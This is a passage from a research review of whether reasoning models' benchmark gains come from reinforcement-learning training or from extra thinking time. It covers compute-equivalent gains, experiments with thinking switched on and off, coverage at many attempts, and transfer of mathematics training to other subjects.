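The knowledge condition is hard to test, partly because nobody has an independent measure of "enough knowledge". After a model succeeds in a subject, one can always say that it must have known enough. The checking condition is easier to test, because a researcher can decide beforehand whether a program can grade the answers.

### A score as one point on a curve

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, questions whether there is a single lead to explain. *More compute, more capability* (AISI, 2026) argues that a model's capability is a curve of its score against the computation available. A fixed-budget benchmark records one point on that curve. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

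Suppose two models' scores depend on the number of tokens T they may use, as follows:

model A: 50 + 5 × log₁₀(T / 1,000)

model B: 40 + 15 × log₁₀(T / 1,000)

With 1,000 tokens, A leads B by 50 to 40. With 10,000 they tie at 55, and with 100,000 B leads by 70 to 60. Each ranking is correct for its budget. AISI reports that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, a pattern that would produce such reversals.

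Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) reach a similar position in *GIM* through their work on test design. Their benchmark at Meta has 820 original problems that combine several kinds of reasoning but need little specialist knowledge. They treat each combination of a model and a thinking level as a separate test-taker with its own ability estimate. Most published results report each model at only one thinking level, which they call "increasingly misleading". In their results, the choice of thinking level mattered about as much as the choice of model.

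On this view, the size of the lead depends partly on the unequal budgets behind leaderboard entries. But if one model scores higher at every budget, its lead is stable for practical purposes, even though the size varies. A model's score may also keep rising with more thinking because of its training, which the curve alone wouldn't show. Measuring whole curves is therefore more useful for testing the other explanations than for replacing them.

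### Predictions in four tests

The four explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher switches thinking off, raises the thinking budget, tests a subject not covered in training, or uses new problems. Their proponents state some of these predictions, and the others follow from their arguments.

| Test | Thinking time | Training | Knowledge and checking | Capability as a curve |
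|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, same model | Large loss on questions with many steps | Much of the lead survives | Losses mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming | Loss depends on the budget when thinking was on |
| Larger budget | Steady gains on questions within reach | Extra attempts let the untrained model catch up | Gains where the model can check its work | Unequal gains, so ranks can change |
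| Subject outside the training | Lead holds if the model has the facts | Lead shrinks or disappears | Lead shrinks unless the model knows the subject and can check answers | A separate curve, and perhaps a different ranking |
| New problems | Lead grows, because recall no longer helps | Lead holds for familiar kinds of problem | Lead holds on closed questions in well-covered subjects | A low score at a small budget settles little |

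Switching thinking off can help separate the effect of thinking time from that of training, but the share credited to each depends on which is added first. Suppose a model without reasoning training scores 40 with short answers and 45 when prompted to write long ones. After training, it scores 55 with thinking off and 80 with thinking on, so the total gain is 40 points, from 40 to 80. If training is added first, it is credited with 15 points and thinking with 25. If thinking is added first, it is credited with 5 points and training with 35. Training alone adds 15 points, long answers alone add 5, and the remaining 20 appear only when the model has both.

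Much of the disagreement between the first two camps may be about how to count those shared points. When the same trained model is run with thinking on and off, they always count as gains from thinking time. Epoch AI compared Claude models this way when it estimated that training and thinking time contributed about equally. If a trained and an untrained model were compared, both with long budgets, the shared points would count as gains from training. Shared points probably exist, because prompting older models for longer chains brought quickly diminishing returns.

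Raising the budget can mean a longer chain or more attempts, and the training explanation is mainly about attempts. If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, it needs 50 attempts on average to get a right answer. If training raises that rate to 40%, it needs 2.5. On that problem, training has cut test-time compute by a factor of 20, provided there is a way to recognise the right answer. A proof checker or software tests can do this, so extra attempts should close much of the gap in programming and formal mathematics. Without a checker, the user has to rely on one answer or a vote, and the trained model should keep its lead however many attempts the base model makes. AISI similarly suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can test its own work, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

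Subjects that reasoning models were not trained on are hard to find, because the leading companies do not publish everything they train on. The most informative test would use a subject that developers have neglected but in which a model can easily check its answers. Reasoning models should still lead there if checking matters mainly while answering, but the lead should be small if checking matters mainly as a source of training rewards. The small gains that Epoch AI found in fiction writing and in locating photographs fit both possibilities, because developers had probably trained little on either task and a model cannot easily check its answers in them.

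Some new problems are less familiar to a model than others. This year's mathematics contest contains unseen questions, but they resemble those of earlier years, and only the strictest version of the memorisation worry predicts a collapse on them. A new kind of problem is a harder test, but developers can make it more familiar to a model without seeing the test problems. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model generates puzzles similar to the public examples, solves them, verifies the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this for millions of puzzles could cover the whole family so densely that the model no longer has to adapt much to the private test set. The foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. High scores on them could therefore reflect thinking time, training or both, and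 separating the two requires private problems that differ in kind from every published example.

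## How much comes from training and how much from thinking time

### The compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI's estimate that training and thinking time contributed about equally depends on expressing both as multiples of pre-training compute, called compute-equivalent gains. The method works because more pre-training compute reliably raises scores within one company's family of models.

The calculation starts with the scores of several models from one family on one test. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve that gives the score s, as a fraction between 0 and 1, for any amount of pre-training compute C. A common curve of this kind is:

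s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

The family's existing scores fix a and b. The researchers then find the reasoning model's score on the curve, read off the compute that corresponds to it, and divide that by the chat model's own pre-training compute. If the chat model's score s₀ lies on the curve and the reasoning model scored s₁, the result is:

log₁₀(gain) = [ln(s₁ / (1 − s₁)) − ln(s₀ / (1 − s₀))] / b

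Suppose b is 1.1, the chat model scores 50% and the reasoning model scores 75%. The bracket is then ln 3 − ln 1 ≈ 1.1, so log₁₀(gain) is about 1 and the gain is about 10.

On GPQA Diamond, this method gives o1 a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Epoch AI repeated it on two mathematics tests and with other pairs of models. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the chat model, so the gain was very large relative to the added compute.

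To divide the gain between training and thinking time, Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. This is plausible because Anthropic described 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgrade of 3.5. Under that assumption, the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off comes from training, and the further gain from turning thinking on comes from thinking time. Epoch AI found a roughly even split. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 × 3.2, not 5 + 5.

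Two equal factors of compute can add different numbers of percentage points to a score. In the example above, the first factor of 3.2 would raise the score from 50% to about 63%, and the second would raise it to 75%. From a starting score of 10%, the same two factors would raise it to 16% and then to 25%.

Epoch AI calls parts of its own method "quite suspicious". The estimated gain depends on the thinking budget and the test. Versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger budgets tend to show larger gains, and with the largest budget, the gain on a mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. The curve leaves out other improvements in pre-training, which could make the estimate too low. The pairings of reasoning models with base models are partly guesses (o3 may derive from GPT-4.1, not GPT-4o), there are few data points, and some models may have seen the test questions in training. A very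 large gain is also hypothetical, because not enough text exists for the equivalent pre-training run.

### Matching the token counts

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the step between them, which was supposed to measure training alone, also included some extra thinking time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, corrected for this using the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025).

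Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the average number of tokens it wrote, and the points fell close to a straight line. The line shows what Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score if it wrote as few tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference between that score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

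| Test | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The last share is probably too high, because a score can't follow a straight line all the way to 100%. Ord found that training still contributed much less than thinking time when using an S-shaped curve.

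These shares measure how much of its lead the trained model would lose if it had to write as briefly as its predecessor, not how much the predecessor would have gained by writing more. Ord credits reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use chains up to 30 times as long productively, so most of the points in the third column depend on both the training and the extra tokens. Separating the two would require making Claude 3.5 Sonnet write at that length, which neither analysis does.

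The balance may also shift as developers use more reinforcement learning. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking, so matching the effect of 100 times more thinking would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Later models fit this pattern. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens.

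Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer chains, but treats the 10,000 figure with caution because it rests on slopes read from a few points and training methods have probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. Epoch AI also notes that the thinking needed for a fixed score falls quickly. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December 2025. Better pre-training and data contributed to that drop alongside reinforcement learning, but it still means that a split measured on Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not hold for the models of late 2026.

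### Switching thinking off

Testing a single set of weights with thinking on and off avoids having to guess which model descends from which. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, and also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an earlier chat model of similar size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

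| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59.9 (703) | 82.9 (958) | 92.8 (4,384) |
| GPQA | 30.2 (775) | 47.9 (1,365) | 59.1 (7,451) |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 (1,729) | 24.0 (4,062) | 63.3 (11,395) |

On school-level mathematics and GPQA, most of the newer model's improvement over the older one appeared with thinking off. On the AIME, turning thinking on added 39 points, more than twice the 17-point gap between the two models without it. The gains with thinking off also include a generation of better pre-training, so they overstate the effect of reasoning training.

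Thinking makes less difference for larger and newer models on tests outside competition mathematics. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which asks models to sort astronomical observations into five classes, compared five model families with thinking on and off. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B each gained 7 to 12 points from thinking. *ActuBench* (2026) made six such comparisons on multiple-choice actuarial questions and found an average gain of about three and a half points at two and a half times the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 98%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two points. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking left scores unchanged or lowered them on some simple tasks that involve manipulating the characters in a word or string.

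Ma and colleagues replaced a reasoning model's thinking with a ready-made sentence, and their results are the strongest published evidence that most of the advantage of such models comes from training. They tested a distilled model with 32 billion weights on seven sets of problems in competition mathematics, programming and formal proof. With no limit on length, the model did no worse without thinking on the two proof benchmarks, although it used less than a third of the tokens. On the other five sets, a single attempt without thinking did worse than one with it.

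Ma and colleagues then used budget forcing to hold both versions to the same token limit. On AMC 2023, an easier contest than the AIME, the version without thinking scored 51.3% at 700 tokens, compared with 28.9% for the version with thinking. The version without thinking stayed ahead on most tests up to about 3,000 tokens. At around 3,500, thinking gave better results on a single attempt.

The low-budget results partly reflect how the limit works. A model trained to explore for thousands of tokens has often not begun its solution when it is stopped after 700, whereas the version without thinking starts on the solution at once. The comparison shows that long thinking is a poor use of a small budget, not that thinking is unnecessary when the budget is large.

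Parallel attempts helped the version without thinking, but mainly when a checker could identify a correct one. On AIME 2025, at least one of its attempts was right on 53.7% of problems, compared with 40.0% for the version with thinking. When no answer key was available, the best selection method chose the right answer on 33.3% of problems without thinking and 30.0% with thinking, a difference of one problem in thirty.

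### What remains when thinking is off

Turning thinking "on" or "off" means different things for different models. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tried to switch thinking off on models from five companies, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash could only be reduced to minimal thinking. At the lightest available thinking level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 thinking tokens per question and Qwen3.5-397B averaged 2,639. When a study compares "thinking" with "no thinking" across companies, one model can therefore be using 80 times as many thinking tokens as another.

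A model can still reason in its answer when thinking is fully switched off. Wang and colleagues used another language model to check the answers that three sizes of Qwen3 gave with thinking off. It found written reasoning in 92% to 100% of them, and some contained the "wait" and "hmm" typical of thinking tokens. A score with thinking off therefore measures training plus a moderate amount of thinking.

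Training a model with thinking off can increase how much it reasons in its answers. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B with thinking off. Its accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words that signal reconsideration became ten times as frequent, so the gain may not come from training alone. The original model scored 74% with thinking on.

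To find out whether the model had learned anything new, Zhu and colleagues amplified the change in its weights and tested it again. Accuracy rose to 72% but never passed the original 74%. Some of the amplified models also wrote the marker that closes a thinking section when no such section was open. The researchers then restored the original values of the part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes thinking on from thinking off, which removed 75% of the gain. The training had apparently mostly brought back thinking that the switch was meant to suppress.

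Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, measured the same effect in three small models with three training methods. They treated a model's weights and its degree of internal "engagement" with thinking as two separate variables, and estimated four scores:

- Y₀₀: original weights, original engagement
- Y₀₁: original weights, raised to the trained model's engagement
- Y₁₀: trained weights, lowered to the original engagement
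- Y₁₁: trained weights, trained engagement

To change engagement without touching the weights, they added or subtracted a fixed pattern in the model's activations, namely the average difference between its activity with thinking on and off. The share of the gain that depends on leaked thinking is:

leakage ratio = (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀) / (Y₁₁ − Y₀₀)

If training raises a score from 30 to 50, and lowering engagement brings it back to 40, the ratio is 50%. Across nine trained versions that had improved, the ratio ranged from 42% to 79%. Pushing the original weights towards thinking, without any training, recovered 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain.

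These models are small (8 billion weights or fewer) and had already been through reasoning training, so the results concern a second round of training and don't directly apply to the step from a chat model to o1. They do weaken one common argument for crediting training, which is that a reasoning model still beats its predecessor with thinking off. Part of that advantage may come from thinking the model does in its answer, as Ord's correction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also suggests.

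### Models that may not write any steps

A stricter test prevents the model from writing any reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) reports such a test, run by a team that included Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and fixed answer formats to make them answer without a chain of thought (CoT). They estimated how long each question takes a person and fitted a curve of each model's success rate against that time. A model's 50% time horizon is the question length at which its curve predicts 50% success.

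Without written steps, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. By another measure, it could answer half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 thinking tokens. The horizon without steps had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. METR found that the horizon with written steps doubled every 182 days on software tasks. That is about a fourfold increase each year, compared with slightly less than twofold without steps. Ward and colleagues find that the two trends diverge after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the capability gained since then to written reasoning.

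The gap between the two rates is only a rough measure of what written steps add, because the rates come from different kinds of task. METR's tasks are long software jobs in which a model uses tools, while the no-steps benchmarks are mostly shorter questions. The human times are also uncertain, because the team used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for some benchmarks. Forcing an instant answer may handicap models trained to think first, so the true no-steps horizon could be longer.

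The improvement without written steps can't all be credited to reasoning training either, because the trend starts with GPT-2, five years before o1, and includes the effects of every increase in model size and improvement in data since then. Models have kept getting better at what they can do in a single pass, but this accounts for a minority of recent progress on long tasks.

### Chat models that learned from reasoning models

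The comparisons so far treat the chat model as a model without reasoning training, but many chat models have learned from reasoning models through distillation. Epoch AI suspects that xAI used distillation to train Grok 3, because the version without reasoning did well on the 2025 AIME.

DeepSeek's pair has the same problem. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an early version of R1 built on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning, so its 6.6-point gap with R1 on the Capabilities Index probably understates what reasoning added.

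Wang and colleagues measured how much training on reasoning traces can improve a model's answers when thinking is off. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on 80,000 mathematics examples. One version saw only R1's long reasoning, one saw only short solutions, and one saw a mixture. With thinking off, the mixed version scored 77.4% on MATH500, 24 points higher than the 53.1% scored by the version trained only on short solutions.

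The mixed version's higher scores with thinking off came with much longer answers, which averaged 2,971 tokens, against 430 for the version trained on short solutions. On AIME 2024, where the mixed version's answers stayed short, its lead nearly vanished, at 5.0% against 2.3%. With thinking on, it scored 29.3%. Learning from traces seems to have helped the model mostly by teaching it to write longer answers.

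### An experiment that could settle the split

Separating the effects of training and thinking time cleanly requires testing the same model before and after reasoning training, each time at both short and long token counts. This gives four scores, as in Liu and Honavar's design, but the starting model must have had no earlier exposure to reasoning traces. That is hard to guarantee if its pre-training text dates from 2025 or later, since the text may include reasoning models' output.

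The experimenters would have to count every token the model writes, including those in answers with thinking off. To make the comparison fair, they would also have to let the untrained version use a long budget, both in one chain extended by blocking the token that ends the answer and in many separate attempts. Testing versions of the model saved at several stages of reinforcement learning would also show whether more training mainly raises the score at a fixed length or mainly extends the length at which more thinking still improves the score.

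The evidence on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 suggests that most of the trained model's lead appears only when training and a long thinking budget are combined. Thinking time would explain most of the lead if the untrained model closed most of the gap with a long budget, but the quickly diminishing returns of GPT-4's prompted chains make this unlikely. Ord's results at equal token counts are evidence against the third possibility, that training explains most of the lead and the trained model would keep it at a short budget. If the lead does need both, any single percentage depends on a rule for sharing the joint gain. One neutral rule averages each cause's contribution over the two orders in which the causes could be added. In the earlier invented example, where the score rose from 40 to 80, this gives training 25 points and thinking time 15.

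Ord notes that people inside the leading companies could easily do this kind of analysis. Outsiders have to work from public releases, which combine reasoning training with every other change the developer made since the last version.

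## What the training changes, and whether it carries over to other subjects

Researchers outside the leading companies cannot examine o1 or GPT-6 Astra at each stage of training, but they can train small open models and compare each one before and after. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find or also lets it solve new problems. These experiments also show whether training on mathematics or programming improves a model at anything else.

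### One attempt and many attempts

Yue and colleagues claim that training adds no new abilities. Their evidence is coverage, the share of problems a model can solve within a practical number of attempts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5 in mathematics, and with enough attempts the base models overtook the trained versions on every benchmark. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

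They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at three points along the way. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

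By step 450 the model had worked on each training problem about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450 its accuracy on those problems rose by 16 points, but its accuracy on new ones rose by only 3 points, and coverage fell on both sets. Much of the later training probably fitted the model to particular problems.

Accuracy can rise while coverage falls because the two measures weight problems differently. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. Training then raises the first problem to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%. Pass@1 is now 45%, but pass@256 is about 61%, because 256 attempts at the second problem have a 23% chance of including a right answer.

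A base model might also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, which would inflate its coverage. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found sound reasoning in at least one attempt at 24 of them. On AIME 2024 the trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved the same 19 and four more. The pattern was similar in programming, where luck matters less because a solution has to pass every test. In one block of problems the trained model solved 20 and the base model solved 23, including all but one of the trained model's 20.

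*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before training and right afterwards. But when the researchers sampled the untrained model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. The problems were easy and the training was short, and the paper found that short training mostly changes how a model formats its work. Longer training could add modest improvements in reasoning.

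### When coverage grows

A fall in total coverage can hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked each problem through training. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training on checkable answers.) The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts but stopped solving others, and the losses increasingly offset the gains as training went on. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes such losses to interference between problems, which leads the model to improve most on those it already solved often and neglect those it rarely solved.

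The choice of training problems can change the result. In the overtraining experiments, updating only on problems that the model had failed in all eight training attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updating on problems with more successes could lower it. DeepSeek's formula gives no signal when every attempt in a group fails, so a gain from such problems requires either an occasional later success or a training rule that also uses failures. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly recommends concentrating on one solution for easy problems and preserving variety for borderline ones. It argues that without exploration from outside, ordinary training can only reweight what the base model would already have sampled.

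The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal version of that limit, a proof by Davis and Recht that training of this kind cannot make progress if the base model can't generate any correct answer. In practice, progress depends on whether the model produces correct answers often enough during training to be rewarded for them, and longer training gives it more chances to do so.

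*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) explains the conflicting findings by the length of training. On this account, the model first exploits what already works, which can narrow its coverage, and prolonged training then encourages exploration, which widens it. The best-known evidence that prolonged training widens coverage comes from the ProRL paper by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025). But in Yue and colleagues' experiment, coverage kept falling as training went on, so longer training alone is not enough to widen it.

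*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a companion report to ProRL, describes how the researchers kept a long training run productive. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours on five kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Long runs often fail because the model settles on a narrow set of outputs and stops exploring. To prevent this, the team sampled attempts with more randomness and penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which they replaced with a more recent version whenever progress stalled. Average single-attempt scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

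That report measured accuracy, not coverage, and part of the logic gain came from formatting, because the starting model often put answers in the wrong kind of brackets. The starting model had also been distilled from R1's solutions. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. A long training run that starts from a distilled model therefore has more good solutions to reinforce than one that starts from a base model.

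Weak models have the most room to gain coverage. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, applied standard reinforcement learning to Llama 3.2 3B. Its pass@64 rose on all four mathematics tests, including from 13.3% to 20.9% on AIME 2024 and from 22.5% to 43.7% on AMC 2023. A stronger distilled model gained less, and its pass@64 on the MATH problems fell by a point. Sixty-four attempts may be too few to show a crossover, which appeared only after hundreds of attempts in some of Yue and colleagues' tests.

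Training with tools may also widen coverage, as Yue and colleagues had suggested. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents before and after reinforcement learning. In one of its three task categories, the trained agent scored slightly lower than the base agent with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but higher with 64 attempts (81% against 77%). This reverses the pattern in single-answer mathematics, but the lead at 64 attempts is four points in one category, and in another category the agents' scores showed no consistent order.

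### The same mathematics training in two models

Cheng and colleagues measured coverage and transfer on the same models in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. They also trained a second copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

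| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma before | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (correct tool calls) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
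| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing appropriately) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's score on eight of 14 tests outside mathematics and lowered it on six, while Gemma gained on four and lost on ten. Some of Qwen's gains may only reflect better-formed answers, because it started as a raw base model, whereas Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions. Losses can also come from badly formed answers. When asked for facts about axolotls, the untrained Qwen made one correct tool call and stopped. The trained Qwen made the same call, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, and the grader marked its response wrong.

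Training by imitation produced larger gains and larger losses than reinforcement learning. Training Qwen on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model raised its AIME 2024 score from 14.3% to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after reinforcement learning. But its scores fell on ten of the 14 outside tests, and Gemma's fell on all 14 after training on the same solutions.

To measure coverage, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to every question in six tests. These are Qwen's scores before and after training on mathematics alone, using slightly different sampling settings from those above.

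| Test | Before, pass@1 | After, pass@1 | Before, pass@1,024 | After, pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

Across the three trained models, coverage fell in 11 of 18 comparisons. Several of the changes are too small to mean much. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems. The untrained model solved one of them three times and the other once in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model never solved either. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems. On GPQA Diamond, even random guessing would find the right option within 1,024 attempts, so a score below 100% means that the model consistently chose wrong options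 on some questions. The trained model did so on five of the 198 questions.

The BoxNet result is less likely to be noise. The task is to plan moves that bring coloured boxes to their targets, and all three trained models covered more of its 100 puzzles than before training. Gemma's coverage rose from 16 to 30 puzzles even though its accuracy with one attempt fell. On one puzzle, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so training on mathematics led to at least a 240-fold increase in Gemma's success rate on a planning puzzle it had not trained on.

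Gains and losses also occurred within a single test. After training on mathematics and code together, Qwen solved 12 CodeContests problems that it had never solved before, but could no longer solve 22 that it had. One of those 22 problems asks for the sum of all pairwise differences among up to 100,000 numbers. The untrained model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the numbers first. After training, every program it wrote was too slow.

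Cheng and colleagues had Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after training, and compared the strategies it used. A language model described the main method in each answer and grouped answers that used the same one, and a second model checked the groupings. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from all 16 of the untrained model's answers to the same question. In one programming question, all 16 of the untrained model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

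The untrained model may already use a strategy that doesn't appear in 16 of its answers. If it used the strategy 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance of not seeing it in 16 answers. The finding is therefore compatible with training that only makes rare strategies common.

### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses by splitting the writing of an answer into two stages. The model first chooses a strategy z for the question x, then writes an answer y using that strategy:

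p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Training changes how often the model chooses each strategy on the training problems, and this change carries over to other problems that look similar to the model. In the simplest case, with one training problem, the rule for a new problem is:

new share of z ∝ old share of z × (factor by which training changed z)ᶜ

Here c measures how much the model's internal representation of the new problem overlaps with its representation of the training problem. The shares of all strategies are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

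Suppose a model can either derive a formula or search through all cases. On the training problem, where only the formula works, training raises the share of attempts that derive it from 25% to 75%, a factor of 3. The share that search falls from 75% to 25%, a factor of ⅓. On a new problem, the model originally derives a formula 10% of the time and searches 90% of the time. If c is 1, the new weights are 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.3, so the model now uses each strategy half the time.

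Whether that helps depends on what the new problem requires. Suppose the model carries out either strategy correctly 60% of the time. If only the formula works, accuracy rises from 6% to 30%, which is transfer. If only searching works, accuracy falls from 54% to 30%, which is forgetting. With c at 0.5, the shift is smaller and the two accuracies become 15% and 45%. Because the outcome also depends on how often the model originally used each strategy, two models that learn from the same problems can move in opposite directions.

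The same rule explains how coverage can grow or shrink. Coverage at 1,024 attempts depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in 1,000 tries. Suppose heavier training makes the odds of choosing the formula 100 times higher. If the model used to solve a problem with a formula once in 10,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to nearly 100%. If a problem needs a search, which the model used to choose once in 100 attempts, that chance falls from nearly 100% to about 10%.

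No new strategy appears in either case, so the wider coverage on BoxNet does not show that the model learned one. But the theory can't rule out that training creates new strategies, because it assumes a fixed list from the start. It also assumes that the training problems don't overlap, which simplifies the proofs but is unlikely to hold for 48,000 mathematics problems.

### Other studies of transfer between subjects

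Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found much less transfer. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on over 50,000 mathematics problems. Scores rose on every mathematics test, from grade-school problems to the AIME, but barely changed on programming and graduate-level science questions. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

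Their study used an earlier generation of models than Cheng and colleagues' and capped training attempts at 4,096 tokens rather than 16,384. Either difference could matter. A shorter cap leaves less room to learn habits such as rechecking, which might be the part of mathematical training that helps most in other subjects. Neither study varied the cap, so this is a guess. The tests outside mathematics were also small, with 200 logic puzzles and 164 programming problems, although the larger models' decline in logic fits the forgetting that Cheng and colleagues later found in a different family of models.

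Learning to use a tool seems to carry over better. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught two Qwen3 reasoning models to run short programs while they reasoned. Both were trained only on math problems, first by imitating a stronger model's solutions and then by reinforcement learning. The larger model, with 30 billion weights, improved from 44.9% to 53.0% on FrontierScience, from 71.2% to 75.4% on GPQA Diamond and from 61.5% to 73.2% on LiveCodeBench. The smaller one gained 4 to 15 points on the same tests.

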